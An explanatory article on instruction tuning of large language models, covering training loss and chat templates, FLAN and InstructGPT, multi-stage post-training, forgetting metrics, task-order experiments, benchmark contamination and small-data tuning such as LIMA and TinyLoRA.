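# Instruction tuning of large language models: what it changes, how task order matters, and what happens to pre-trained skills

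## What instruction tuning is and how its effects are measured

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first train it on an enormous collection of web pages, books and code, only to predict the next token. This stage is called pre-training, and it produces a base model. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further trains the base model on pairs of instructions and desired responses so that it does what a user asks instead of continuing the text.

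The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares a base model with a tuned model on the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, has 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, inside the network). It correctly continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline from an internet gambling law, a treaty on plant varieties and finally the calendar of 2009. The tuned model, Tülu 3 405B from the Allen Institute for AI, also names Bush but stops after two sentences, which say that he was president and that his two terms ran from January 2001 to January 2009.

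A base model can answer many questions if the prompt looks like text in which an answer comes next. The machine-learning educator Sebastian Raschka gives the example of a prompt that ends with a question about the capital of France and the word "Answer:", which "Paris" is likely to follow. A request for a JSON object (a structured data format) with one exact key and no other text is harder, because pre-training doesn't specifically penalise a model for ignoring one of the constraints.

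### One training pair, step by step

*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates instruction tuning with a request for a tiramisu recipe and a response that begins "Tiramisu is made by". Given only the request, a base model might continue with a second request, this time for cake. According to the paper's web summary, base models usually produce further questions and stray formatting.

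To turn the pair into training data, a script called a chat template first joins the two texts and marks who is speaking. In the format that Hewitt and colleagues use, the sequence consists of a beginning marker, a marker that opens the user's turn, the instruction, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the response and an end marker. Many templates also leave room at the top for a system message with standing instructions. A tokenizer then cuts the string into tokens.

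The model processes this sequence in one pass and outputs, at each position, a probability distribution over the next token. It always has the correct earlier tokens of the response in front of it, never its own guesses (practitioners call this teacher forcing). Write x for the instruction with its markers and y₁, …, y_T for the tokens of the response, end marker included. The loss, the number that training tries to lower, is

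L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the response tokens only. Suppose the response had just three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Their losses are 0.69, 1.61 and 2.30, which add up to 4.61. That is also the negative logarithm of 0.01, the probability of the whole response. Training software usually reports the average per token, and No Starch Press' *The Craft of Post-Training* (2026) translates two such averages back: a loss of 2.3 corresponds to a probability of about 0.1 for the correct token, and a loss of 1.8 to about 0.165.

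In the last step, backpropagation computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and an optimiser adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Real runs do this for a batch of pairs at a time. OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute, used 256 sequences per batch in post-training, compared with 1,024 in the pre-training of its 7-billion-parameter version. Full fine-tuning changes the same weights that store everything from pre-training, so training on recipes can disturb an unrelated skill.

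Training restricts the loss to the response by multiplying each token's term by one or zero. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) uses one for every assistant token in a conversation and zero for every user token. Another common choice counts only the final assistant turn. The instruction still affects the result because every prediction depends on it, but the model is not trained to predict the instruction itself. Because the end marker counts as part of the response, the model is also trained to stop, which the Llama base model above failed to do.

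Masking the prompt is a convention, and researchers have tried alternatives. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) includes the instruction's tokens in the loss and leaves out only the fixed template markers. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Renduchintala, 2025) describes 525 models trained with different weights on prompt and response tokens, instead of the usual zero for prompt tokens and one for response tokens.

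Chat templates matter for testing as much as for training. Raschka warns that a tuned model can do much worse when a tester uses the wrong template or omits a required marker, even if the visible wording of the prompt is correct. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) added instruction data to the late part of base-model training, with and without special marker tokens that had not appeared in pre-training. Including the markers reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 49.43% to 0. When they kept the template but wrote its markers in ordinary text, accuracy was 46.02%. The model had started to emit the special tokens in its answers, and most of the drop occurred because the scoring script could not parse them, so a benchmark score of zero is weak evidence, by itself, that a model has lost a skill.

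### From FLAN to multi-stage post-training

Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google introduced the term "instruction tuning" in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021). They rewrote 62 existing language datasets as instructions, using ten hand-written templates for each, and tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on the mixture. The tuned model, FLAN, beat the untuned version on most kinds of task left out of the tuning data. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) used a similar method, with a large collection of prompts, to train a model called T0.

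OpenAI trained InstructGPT on data that was closer to what people wanted from a model. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) took prompts from users of OpenAI's API and from hired labelers. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the requests, while classification and question answering, which are common in academic datasets, made up about 18%. They tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with responses written by labelers. They then trained a reward model to predict which of several outputs a labeler would prefer, and used reinforcement learning to push the tuned model towards outputs with a high predicted reward.

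Instruction tuning is still usually the first stage of post-training, which covers all training after pre-training. The Tülu 3 recipe starts with about a million instruction examples. It then applies direct preference optimization (DPO) to about a million preference pairs, raising the probability of the better response in each pair relative to the worse one. It finishes with reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can check. Later recipes put more weight on the final stages. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) do all their instruction tuning in a single stage, then a long series of reinforcement learning runs along with distillation, in which the model learns from versions of itself that are stronger in particular domains.

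### Why a released instruct model is a poor test of instruction tuning

An instruct model, meaning one released for following instructions, has usually been through all of these stages. Comparing its scores with those of the matching base model therefore measures the combined effect of all the stages. The Tülu answer about George W. Bush has the same problem, because it came from a model that had also been through preference training and reinforcement learning.

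How much this matters is visible in the scores that Ettinger and colleagues published for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct after each stage:

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition problems) | 6.7 | 23.5 | 44.3 |
| IFEval (checkable constraints on the answer) | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
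| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 67.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 |

The MATH score rose 22 points after instruction tuning had ended. On PopQA, DPO raised the score by about four points, and reinforcement learning then lowered it by more than six. Comparing the base model with the finished one would wrongly attribute the MATH gain and the PopQA drop to instruction tuning.

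A better comparison is possible when developers publish a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, after every stage. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists such sets for OLMo 2 at four sizes from 1 to 32 billion parameters, and for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) adds a model with 16 billion parameters, of which 2.8 billion are active for any one token. *Coopshift* (2026) bases its main analysis on 21 checkpoints from seven model families, with one base, one SFT and one preference-trained or otherwise aligned version of each. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5 through their stages. It also includes a useful control, a version of OLMo 3 that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning without instruction tuning.

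Published checkpoints still need checking, because their labels can hide part of their history. Ettinger and colleagues started the SFT version of Olmo 3 Instruct from the SFT version of Olmo 3 Think, a sibling tuned to write out its reasoning, rather than from the base model, since this raised an intermediate version's average score from 44.5 to 47.8. So the step from "base" to "SFT" in that line, which is one of the seven in *Coopshift*, contains two rounds of instruction tuning. InternLM2's developers released two pre-trained models, one with additional pre-training, and *Coopshift* had to rely on the model's documentation to identify the parent of the SFT version.

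A recent base model may also have been trained on instruction data already. The Olmo 3 team deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in mid-training, the last part of base-model training before the extension to long texts. In a test with the total number of tokens held constant, this raised the average score on their base-model benchmarks from 48.8 to 50.7. When such a model is instruction-tuned, the measured effect is that of additional instruction data. Hewitt and colleagues ran their experiments on an early OLMo model as well as on Llama 2 because the OLMo developers had not intentionally included any instruction data in that model's pre-training.

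The cleanest way to measure the effects of instruction tuning is to tune a copy of a base model and test both, as Wei and colleagues did with FLAN. This costs more than other designs and tends to limit researchers to smaller models and simpler tuning recipes than those in common use.

### Accuracy, forgetting and backward transfer

Accuracy is the share of test questions that a model answers correctly. In a zero-shot test, the prompt contains only the instruction or question. In a few-shot test, it also contains some worked examples, from which the model can pick up the task without any change to its weights. An unseen task is one that the tuning data left out. Wei and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires leaving out every dataset of the same type. For example, a model tested on one entailment dataset, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another,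 must not have been tuned on any entailment dataset.

A base model can fail a zero-shot question because it lacks the skill or because the prompt doesn't make clear that an answer should follow. Worked examples remove much of the second problem, so comparing zero-shot and few-shot scores helps separate the two causes. If tuning brings a large zero-shot gain but a small few-shot gain, the more likely explanation is elicitation, meaning that the training made an existing skill easier to use. Ouyang and colleagues found a similar gap in human ratings, with labelers preferring the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but to GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt only 71% of the time.

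The scoring method can also affect the result. Some tests compare the probabilities that a model gives to the listed options, and others let it write freely and search the text for an answer. Wei and colleagues point out that in the first kind, a model can spread its probability over many ways of saying "yes" and so appear to favour "no". They therefore included the permitted options in the prompt. Open-ended requests often have no correct answer, so researchers report a win rate, which is how often a judge, usually another language model, prefers one model's response to another's. Wang and colleagues found that such judgments rose with the number of different tokens in a response, so a high win rate may partly reflect length and variety.

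Studies that tune a model on several tasks in a row need measures for what happens to the earlier ones. Here is an invented example, with accuracies in per cent:

| | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| After tuning on A | 80 | 38 | 46 |
| After then tuning on B | 84 | 70 | 44 |
| After then tuning on C | 62 | 74 | 90 |

Backward transfer is the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks, measured from just after the model trained on each task to the end of the sequence. For example, if task A went from 80 to 62 (−18) and task B from 70 to 74 (+4), the average is −7, meaning that later training lowered accuracy on average. Forgetting subtracts the final accuracy on each task from the best accuracy at any earlier point in the sequence, then averages the differences. If A had risen to 84 during the tuning on B, its forgetting is 84 − 62 = 22, while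 B's is 70 − 74 = −4, and the average is 9. Some studies may count B's negative value as zero, which would give 11, so comparing figures across studies requires checking which rule each one uses.

Neither formula captures the drop in task C's score from 50 to 44 before the model was trained on C. Training on C then masked this loss. Any skill from pre-training can decline in the same way, and many are never trained on during instruction tuning. For those skills, the relevant comparison is with the base model in the top row.

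Average accuracy can also hide changes that cancel out. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly both before and after tuning, but 15 answers that were right are now wrong and 15 that were wrong are now right. Comparing the answers question by question gives 15 points of forgetting and 15 points of backward transfer, which here means gains on questions the model previously got wrong. Lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests inflate both counts, so some studies correct for chance.

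### KL divergence, LoRA and replay

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a tuned model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's. It is the sum, over all possible next tokens, of the tuned probability multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of the tuned probability to the original one. If the original model gave two tokens 0.5 each and the tuned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.37. Identical predictions give a divergence of zero. Ouyang and colleagues used a KL penalty during reinforcement learning to keep InstructGPT close to the instruction-tuned model it started from.

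LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The addition to a weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million entries, a LoRA of rank 8 trains only 65,536 numbers.

Replay means mixing earlier data, or data resembling the pre-training text, into later training so that the model keeps its old skills. In an early example, reinforcement learning had lowered InstructGPT's scores on several public benchmarks, including ones for reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these declines by adding updates on pre-training text, and labelers liked the model's outputs just as much.

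## Experiments on unseen tasks before and after tuning

The FLAN experiment compared instruction-tuned copies of a model with the untuned original. Wei and colleagues sorted their 62 datasets into twelve clusters by type of task, such as translation, sentiment analysis and closed-book question answering (answering from memory, with no passage to consult). For each cluster they tested, they tuned a separate copy of the base model on the other clusters, leaving out any that were closely related to the test cluster. For example, the copy tested on entailment was tuned without paraphrase data, because learning to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing helps a model judge whether one follows from the other.

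The base model, Google's 137-billion-parameter LaMDA-PT, was pre-trained on a corpus of 2.49 trillion tokens. Tuning increased the number of training steps by less than 2%.

### FLAN against its own base model

The table gives scores on six held-out datasets. In the middle column, the untuned model had up to ten worked examples in its prompt. FLAN's scores are averages over several wordings of the instruction. BLEU and ROUGE-1 measure how much an output's wording overlaps with a reference text, and the other rows show accuracy.

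| Held-out dataset | Untuned, zero-shot | Untuned, few-shot | FLAN, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| TriviaQA (recall of facts) | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| WebNLG (turning data into sentences, ROUGE-1) | 13.9 | 68.3 | 50.6 |
| StoryCloze (choosing the ending of a story) | 79.5 | 83.7 | 92.2 |
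| ANLI, round 1 (hard entailment questions) | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 |

On the first three datasets, a few examples in the prompt improved the untuned model almost exactly as much as instruction tuning did. LaMDA-PT could already translate French, but it rarely did so without examples in the prompt. On WebNLG, the examples helped more than tuning. On these datasets, tuning seems to have elicited skills the model already had. That explanation fits StoryCloze and ANLI less well, because tuning added 13 and 8 points there, while examples helped only a little on StoryCloze and not at all on ANLI.

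The untuned model, LaMDA-PT, was at a disadvantage because it was given prompts that OpenAI's researchers had optimised for GPT-3, and Wei and colleagues didn't look for better ones. Their prompt-tuning experiment partly removes this problem. Prompt tuning keeps the model's weights fixed and trains only a short series of input vectors placed before the question, so each model gets a prompt fitted to it. With a full training set for each task, FLAN still led by 91.7% to 82.0% on RTE, an entailment test, and by 74.0% to 54.9% on WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. On ReCoRD, where the model fills a gap in a text, the scores were nearly equal (85.1% and 84.8%). So a badly chosen prompt probably doesn't explain the whole gain on entailment.

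In zero-shot tests, FLAN also beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, and it beat GPT-3's few-shot scores on 10. These are the experiment's best-known results, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of instruction tuning than the comparison with LaMDA-PT. This is because GPT-3 was pre-trained on different data, and the counts use whichever FLAN template did best on a development set.

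Tuning did little for tasks that resembled pre-training. FLAN beat the untuned model on only three of seven commonsense and coreference datasets, most of which involve completing unfinished text. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, accuracy fell from 57.0% to 56.4%. An instruction adds nothing to this task because a base model already continues text without one.

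Practice on many tasks might produce these gains even without instructions. To check, Wei and colleagues tuned one model on bare inputs and outputs, and another with only the name of the task and dataset before each input. Across four held-out clusters, FLAN averaged 55.2. The model tuned on bare pairs averaged 37.3, but this comparison is a little unfair because its test prompts contained instructions and its training data did not. The model tuned with names averaged only 47.0, even when its test prompts also used names and so matched its training data.

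### More tasks and larger models

Wei and colleagues next varied the number of clusters used for tuning, keeping entailment, closed-book questions and commonsense reasoning for testing. Each added cluster raised the average score except sentiment analysis, which contributed almost nothing. The score was still rising at seven clusters, the most they tried. Using up to four datasets per cluster instead of one raised the average by almost 10%. Writing ten templates for each dataset instead of one made very little difference.

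Tuning improved FLAN's scores on held-out tasks at 68 and 137 billion parameters but lowered them at 8 billion, 2 billion and 422 million. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning roughly 40 tasks may use up a small model's capacity and leave too little for new ones. They didn't test this explanation, and later results make a fixed size threshold unlikely. T0 improved on unseen tasks with 11 billion parameters, not far above the size at which tuning had harmed FLAN. T0 differed from FLAN in its base model, T5, and in having a large set of varied prompts for each task.

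Other groups collected far more tasks. Super-NaturalInstructions, published in 2022, contains more than 1,600 tasks with written definitions. According to *The Right Time Matters* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2024), its main finding was that generalisation improved with more tasks, larger models and an adequate number of examples. The Flan Collection, published in 2023, contains 1,836 tasks and added examples with written-out reasoning. The same paper reports that the reasoning data, more tasks and larger models all improved performance on unseen tasks.

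The clearest test of tasks against model size comes from Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ZeroPrompt*. They combined 80 public Chinese datasets with over 1,000 small tasks from their company's production systems and trained models of three sizes. Unlike FLAN, their models also continued to train on ordinary text. Average scores on unseen production tasks were as follows, with the number of examples counted per answer class:

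| Parameters | 100 tasks, 128 examples | 80 tasks, 1,280 examples | 800 tasks, 128 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion | 70.5 | 82.5 | 87.3 |
| 1.5 billion | 84.0 | 86.2 | 89.2 |
| 12 billion | 84.8 | 88.7 | 89.4 |

The largest model led the smallest by 14 points with 100 tasks, but by only 2 with 800. The last two columns use the same total number of examples, and spreading them over ten times as many tasks raised the smallest model's score by 4.8 points and the largest model's by 0.7. A model with 0.4 billion parameters could clearly benefit from this kind of training, but as described below, the test tasks were much closer to the training tasks than they were in FLAN.

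### How early the gain appears

He and colleagues studied when the improvement happens. They tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which is below FLAN's apparent size threshold, and saved a checkpoint every 10 steps, or 160 examples. They used three collections: Super-NaturalInstructions; the prompt collection behind T0; and Flan-mini, a reduced version of the Flan Collection with chatbot data added.

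On unseen tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, average scores rose from about 15 to over 35 within the first 10 training steps. One pass through that training set, with 746 tasks and 74,317 examples, takes about 4,600 steps. The scores were two versions of ROUGE and exact match, which requires the output to equal the reference answer apart from case, spacing and punctuation. On all three collections, ratings from a reward model levelled off at around 50 steps, and the loss on unseen tasks reached its lowest point in under 50 steps.

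The 160 examples are more likely to have taught the model how to answer than how to do the 119 unseen tasks. Many of the reference answers are short labels, such as "non-overruling" for a sentence from a legal judgment, and a base model that writes the correct label and then keeps writing gets zero for exact match. The prompts also contained two worked examples of each task, so this part of the experiment was a few-shot test by the usual definition. The result fits experiments that tune on only about 1,000 examples.

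He et al. prefer loss to the other measures because it gave smoother curves that were easier to compare across collections. Exact match and ROUGE fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next, and exact match can make gradual progress look sudden because a single wrong character reduces the score to zero. The reward model rated answers to Super-NaturalInstructions much higher than answers to the other two collections, and its ratings for correct and incorrect answers overlapped heavily.

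A lower loss doesn't always mean more correct answers. Suppose a question has two permitted answers, and a base model gives each a probability of 0.1, with the rest spread over other continuations. If tuning raises both to 0.5, the loss on the correct answer falls from 2.30 to 0.69, but the model still rates the wrong answer as equally likely. Loss depends both on how strongly the model favors the correct answer over the wrong one and on how much probability it gives to the permitted answers overall. Early in tuning, the second may account for much of the improvement.

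### Does the order of the examples matter?

He and colleagues then changed the order of the Flan-mini data, using up to 20 examples from each of 1,600 training tasks. A round-robin schedule took one example from every task in turn, a clustered schedule finished one task before starting the next, and a random schedule shuffled all the examples. Round-robin and random gave similar loss curves on the 225 unseen tasks. Under the clustered schedule, the loss on some unseen tasks dropped suddenly, for example at step 400 on one task and step 150 on another, perhaps because the model had just reached relevant training data.

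The sudden drops may not be reliable, since each unseen task had at most five test examples. On one task, the drop disappeared when He and colleagues used a different sample.

To find out which training data was responsible, they used a small embedding model to turn every example into a list of 384 numbers, with similar lists for examples with similar content. They scored each training example by combining its average similarity to the test set with its similarity to the closest test example. They trained on the examples in three orders: nearest first, farthest first and random. Loss on the unseen tasks fell fastest and furthest with nearest first, and farthest first did worse than random. Ordering individual examples by similarity also worked better than ordering whole tasks, which suggests that task labels are a rather crude guide to which data helps.

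Averages can hide a problem here: a training set might contain many examples close to one part of the test set and none close to another. He and colleagues therefore devised a procedure that they call Test-centric Multi-turn Arrangement:

1. For every test example, find the most similar training example.
2. Put these training examples together as the first batch and remove them from the pool.
3. Repeat with what remains until the pool is empty.

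In the nearest-first order, each batch is a little less similar to the test set than the one before. This order again gave the lowest loss, and the farthest-first order gave the highest. The result was the same on Flan-mini and on ShareGPT and No Robots, two chat datasets that are not divided into tasks.

Comparing four runs also helps separate the effect of the data's order from that of its content. A run that used only the nearest examples had much the same loss curve as one that started with the nearest and finished with the farthest, so the distant data added little. A third run used only the farthest examples. A fourth started with the farthest but switched to the nearest halfway through, at around step 950, and its loss then fell well below that of the third, so similar data still helped when it came late.

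He and colleagues conclude from these results that generalisation to unseen tasks is a matter of similarity between individual training and test examples. The evidence that similar data helps is stronger than the evidence that it has to come early. They used a cosine schedule, which shrinks the learning rate, and so the size of each weight update, as training continues. The most useful examples therefore came when updates were large in the nearest-first run and small in the farthest-first run. A constant learning rate would have separated the effect of example order from that of update size. The study also used a single 7-billion-parameter model and only a few runs.

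The ordering depends on the test set, so a developer who doesn't know the future tasks couldn't use it as a curriculum. The embeddings included the reference answers as well as the instructions, so two examples could count as similar because both end in "yes" or "no". Part of the benefit may therefore come from matching the form of the answer rather than the skill.

### How unseen is an unseen task?

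If similarity drives the gain, an experiment's result will depend on how strictly it separates training tasks from test tasks. For Flan-mini, He and colleagues divided the tasks at random. One test task was translating TED talks from Polish to Portuguese, and a random division can easily leave the same talks in other languages among the training tasks. FLAN's rule would have excluded all translation tasks from training.

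*ZeroPrompt* also separates training tasks from test tasks less strictly than FLAN does. One of its categories of production task had 268 tasks for training and 77 for testing. When Xu and colleagues held out two whole categories, more training tasks still improved the scores, but on the public datasets the average did not rise steadily as they added production tasks. Some kinds of task, such as recognising a user's intent, benefited, while others, such as sentiment analysis, did not. Xu and colleagues limit their conclusion to cases where training and test tasks have something in common, which agrees with He and colleagues' account. FLAN's gains on whole clusters of tasks it was not trained on suggest that a fairly distant resemblance can be enough, at least in a large model.

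Test questions can also appear in the pre-training text. Wei and colleagues removed test examples that shared a run of roughly 13 words with LaMDA-PT's training data, then scored FLAN again on the rest. Several datasets overlapped almost completely, but mostly in background passages from sources like Wikipedia rather than in the questions and answers. Among the other datasets, only two had scores more than 1% lower on the remaining examples, and both were text-completion tasks.

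Recent searches for overlap between training and test data are more thorough. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates, and tasks judged to have the same meaning. This kind of search can find copied or reworded questions, but it isn't designed to detect whether a model has had a lot of practice with the same kind of question.

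### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied that kind of practice in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. By "training on the test task" they mean using knowledge of a test when choosing training data, for instance by putting instruction data or question-answer templates into pre-training. They don't consider it cheating, but like the instruction data in Olmo 3's mid-training, it can give a supposedly untuned model much of its practice in advance.

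Researchers tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. After controlling for pre-training compute, models released after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. They then tuned every model on the same data, either about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks or about 600,000 maths problems. The gap shrank to around half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. Most of the change came from the older models, some of which had been at chance level before tuning.

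The researchers also created the gap on purpose, using only older models and tuning one copy of each on the task data for a single pass. The tuned copies outscored the untuned ones by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. Tuning both groups further removed the difference.

The same instruction data could therefore seem to help an older base model a lot and a newer one very little, even if both ended up equally good.

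Test format has a similar effect. MMLU normally lists four answers, and the model picks a letter. In a cloze test, the model is given only the question, and the score depends on which full answer it assigns the highest probability. Newer models had no significant lead on the cloze versions of HellaSwag and ARC, a set of school science questions. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the two tests as multiple choice, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Rewriting MMLU as a cloze test made their lead on it almost disappear. Much of the newer models' apparent advantage in knowledge was skill at picking a letter, so a multiple-choice test can underestimate the knowledge of a base model that lacks this skill.

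The same practice lowers the size a model needs before it shows an ability. The older models stayed near chance on MMLU until pre-training used about 10²² arithmetic operations, roughly the scale of Pythia 6.9B. After tuning on 64,000 task examples, they rose above chance at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, the scale of Pythia 410M. FLAN's size threshold is a different measurement because it concerns whether tuning helps on other tasks. But since a little relevant practice moved the MMLU threshold this far, FLAN's threshold may not depend on model size alone either.

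Equal practice did not close the whole gap between older and newer models. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options per question, the newer models' lead fell only from 3.6 to 2.4 points, and it remained statistically significant both there and on the hardest problems in MATH. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that their tuning data was too unlike these tests, which fits their finding that the lead on MMLU-Pro was no longer significant when they cut the options to four. Alternatively, newer models may really be somewhat better at the hardest questions. The causal argument also assumes that the extra tuning gave every model all the practice it could use, which is easier to believe for MMLU than for advanced maths. The team found much the same pattern in 36 instruction-tuned and chat models.

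### New instructions for a familiar task

*A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models* (2026) tests whether models that describe how a person speaks can follow new instructions for this familiar task. The training instructions are mostly requests for a prose description. The 36 test instructions require other outputs, such as strict JSON, a numerical rating, an answer within a fixed length or a reply in the role of a call-centre evaluator. Every system answers all 36 for 32 recordings, and a language model grades each system's 1,152 outputs from 1 to 10. A model that has learned only the style of its training data should do badly even if it recognises the speaker's tone accurately.

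Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, changed only the wording of an instruction, not what it asks for. The task was to judge whether a passage answers a search query. GPT-5.5 drafted different versions of the instruction, and Choi checked them by hand and revised them as needed. Choi tested Qwen3 Instruct models with ten versions, tuned them on the task with a different version, and tested them again with the same ten. Because these models had already been instruction-tuned, the experiment measures the effect of further tuning on a single task, not the effect of instruction-tuning a base model.

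The scores use nDCG@10, a measure of ranking quality from 0 to 1 that gives more credit for putting relevant passages near the top. Sensitivity is the standard deviation of the score across the ten wordings. The two tuned columns differ in the training instruction, which was short in one and included a detailed definition of relevance in the other.

| Model | Sensitivity before | Tuned with short instruction | Tuned with detailed instruction |
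|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.091 | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.033 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.019 |

Tuning made the two smaller models much less sensitive to wording. The 8-billion-parameter model was already fairly insensitive to it, and neither of its changes was statistically significant. However, the difference between its two tuned versions was reliable and had the same direction in all three training runs. Gemma 2 9B showed a weaker difference in that direction, which could be due to chance, and Mistral 7B showed no such difference.

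Choi's scores for individual wordings show how much a before-and-after result can depend on the prompt. With one wording, tuning on the short instruction raised the smallest model's score from 0.20 to 0.48. With another, the score rose from 0.48 to 0.54. The first gain is more than four times the second, for the same model and the same training. The two wordings differed mostly in their starting scores, as with LaMDA-PT's borrowed prompts.

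The scoring method can change the direction of the result. On a second task, judging whether a product matches a shopping query, Choi scored the 8-billion-parameter model in two ways. When the model wrote out its answer, sensitivity rose after tuning from 0.012 to 0.014 or 0.017, depending on the training instruction. When Choi compared the probabilities of the two permitted labels, sensitivity fell from 0.014 to 0.012 or stayed at 0.014. Average accuracy was almost the same under both methods, and over 99% of the written answers were valid labels, so formatting errors can't explain the disagreement.

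## Experiments on how little tuning is enough

The large gain that He and colleagues found on unseen tasks after only 160 examples fits the "superficial alignment hypothesis" from the year before. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, their term for turning it into a good assistant, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, a base model has already learned many styles of answer and tuning teaches it which one to use, so a small set of examples should be enough.

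### A thousand examples

To test this, Zhou and colleagues tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples. They took 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions, and wrote the other 200 themselves. The prompts varied widely, but the answers all had the tone of a helpful assistant.

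Crowd workers then compared the tuned model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer to be as good or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. LIMA also did better than a copy of the same LLaMA model tuned on 52,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset. This comparison is the most informative because both models had the same pre-training.

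Training a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples didn't raise ChatGPT's ratings of its answers, but filtering the examples for quality raised them by half a point on a six-point scale. Because LIMA was trained only on single exchanges, it handled conversation poorly, failing on 15 of 42 turns. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues to the training data, it failed on 1 of 46.

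These tests measure whether people like an answer, not whether the model can do maths or recall facts. The test prompts were also fairly close to the training data. Zhou and colleagues wrote most of them, and they report significant contact between the groups that wrote the training and test prompts. They also found that LIMA's answers improved while its predictions of held-out text got worse (its loss rose), so they chose the final checkpoint by hand. This raises doubts about studies that rely on loss, such as He and colleagues'.

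### Thirteen parameters

Other researchers have tested how few of a model's parameters need to change. Even at its smallest setting, LoRA trains about 3 million parameters in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes TinyLoRA, a method that trains far fewer. It breaks each weight matrix down into its strongest directions, then recombines them using fixed random matrices and a very short list of trainable parameters, which many matrices can share. Training 13 parameters (26 bytes) raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%.

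This result supports the hypothesis less than it seems to, because the experiment started with an instruct model and trained it with reinforcement learning. Supervised tuning reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120, and it worked best with at least a million. Morris and colleagues suggest that a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information per attempt, nearly all of it useful, while supervised tuning makes the model fit every token of the example, including irrelevant ones.

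The starting score also depends on the test set-up. In a second group of experiments, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before tuning, and training 13 numbers raised this to 91.8%. Much of the 15-point gain may therefore have come from teaching the model to present its answers properly. This explanation is less likely for harder problems. On a set from the AMC, an American maths competition, training 13 numbers raised accuracy from 30.0% to 54.5%, compared with 62.5% for training all the weights.

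### Prompting a base model

The third kind of support comes from work that changes no weights. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) first measured how often a base model and its tuned version choose different tokens. The tuned model answered 1,000 queries, always picking its most probable token. At each position, the researchers gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's choice. Llama 2 7B and its chat version agreed on the top token at 77.7% of positions, and the chat model's token was among the base model's top three at 92.2%. Most disagreements involved words of style or caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", and they were most common near the start of an answer.

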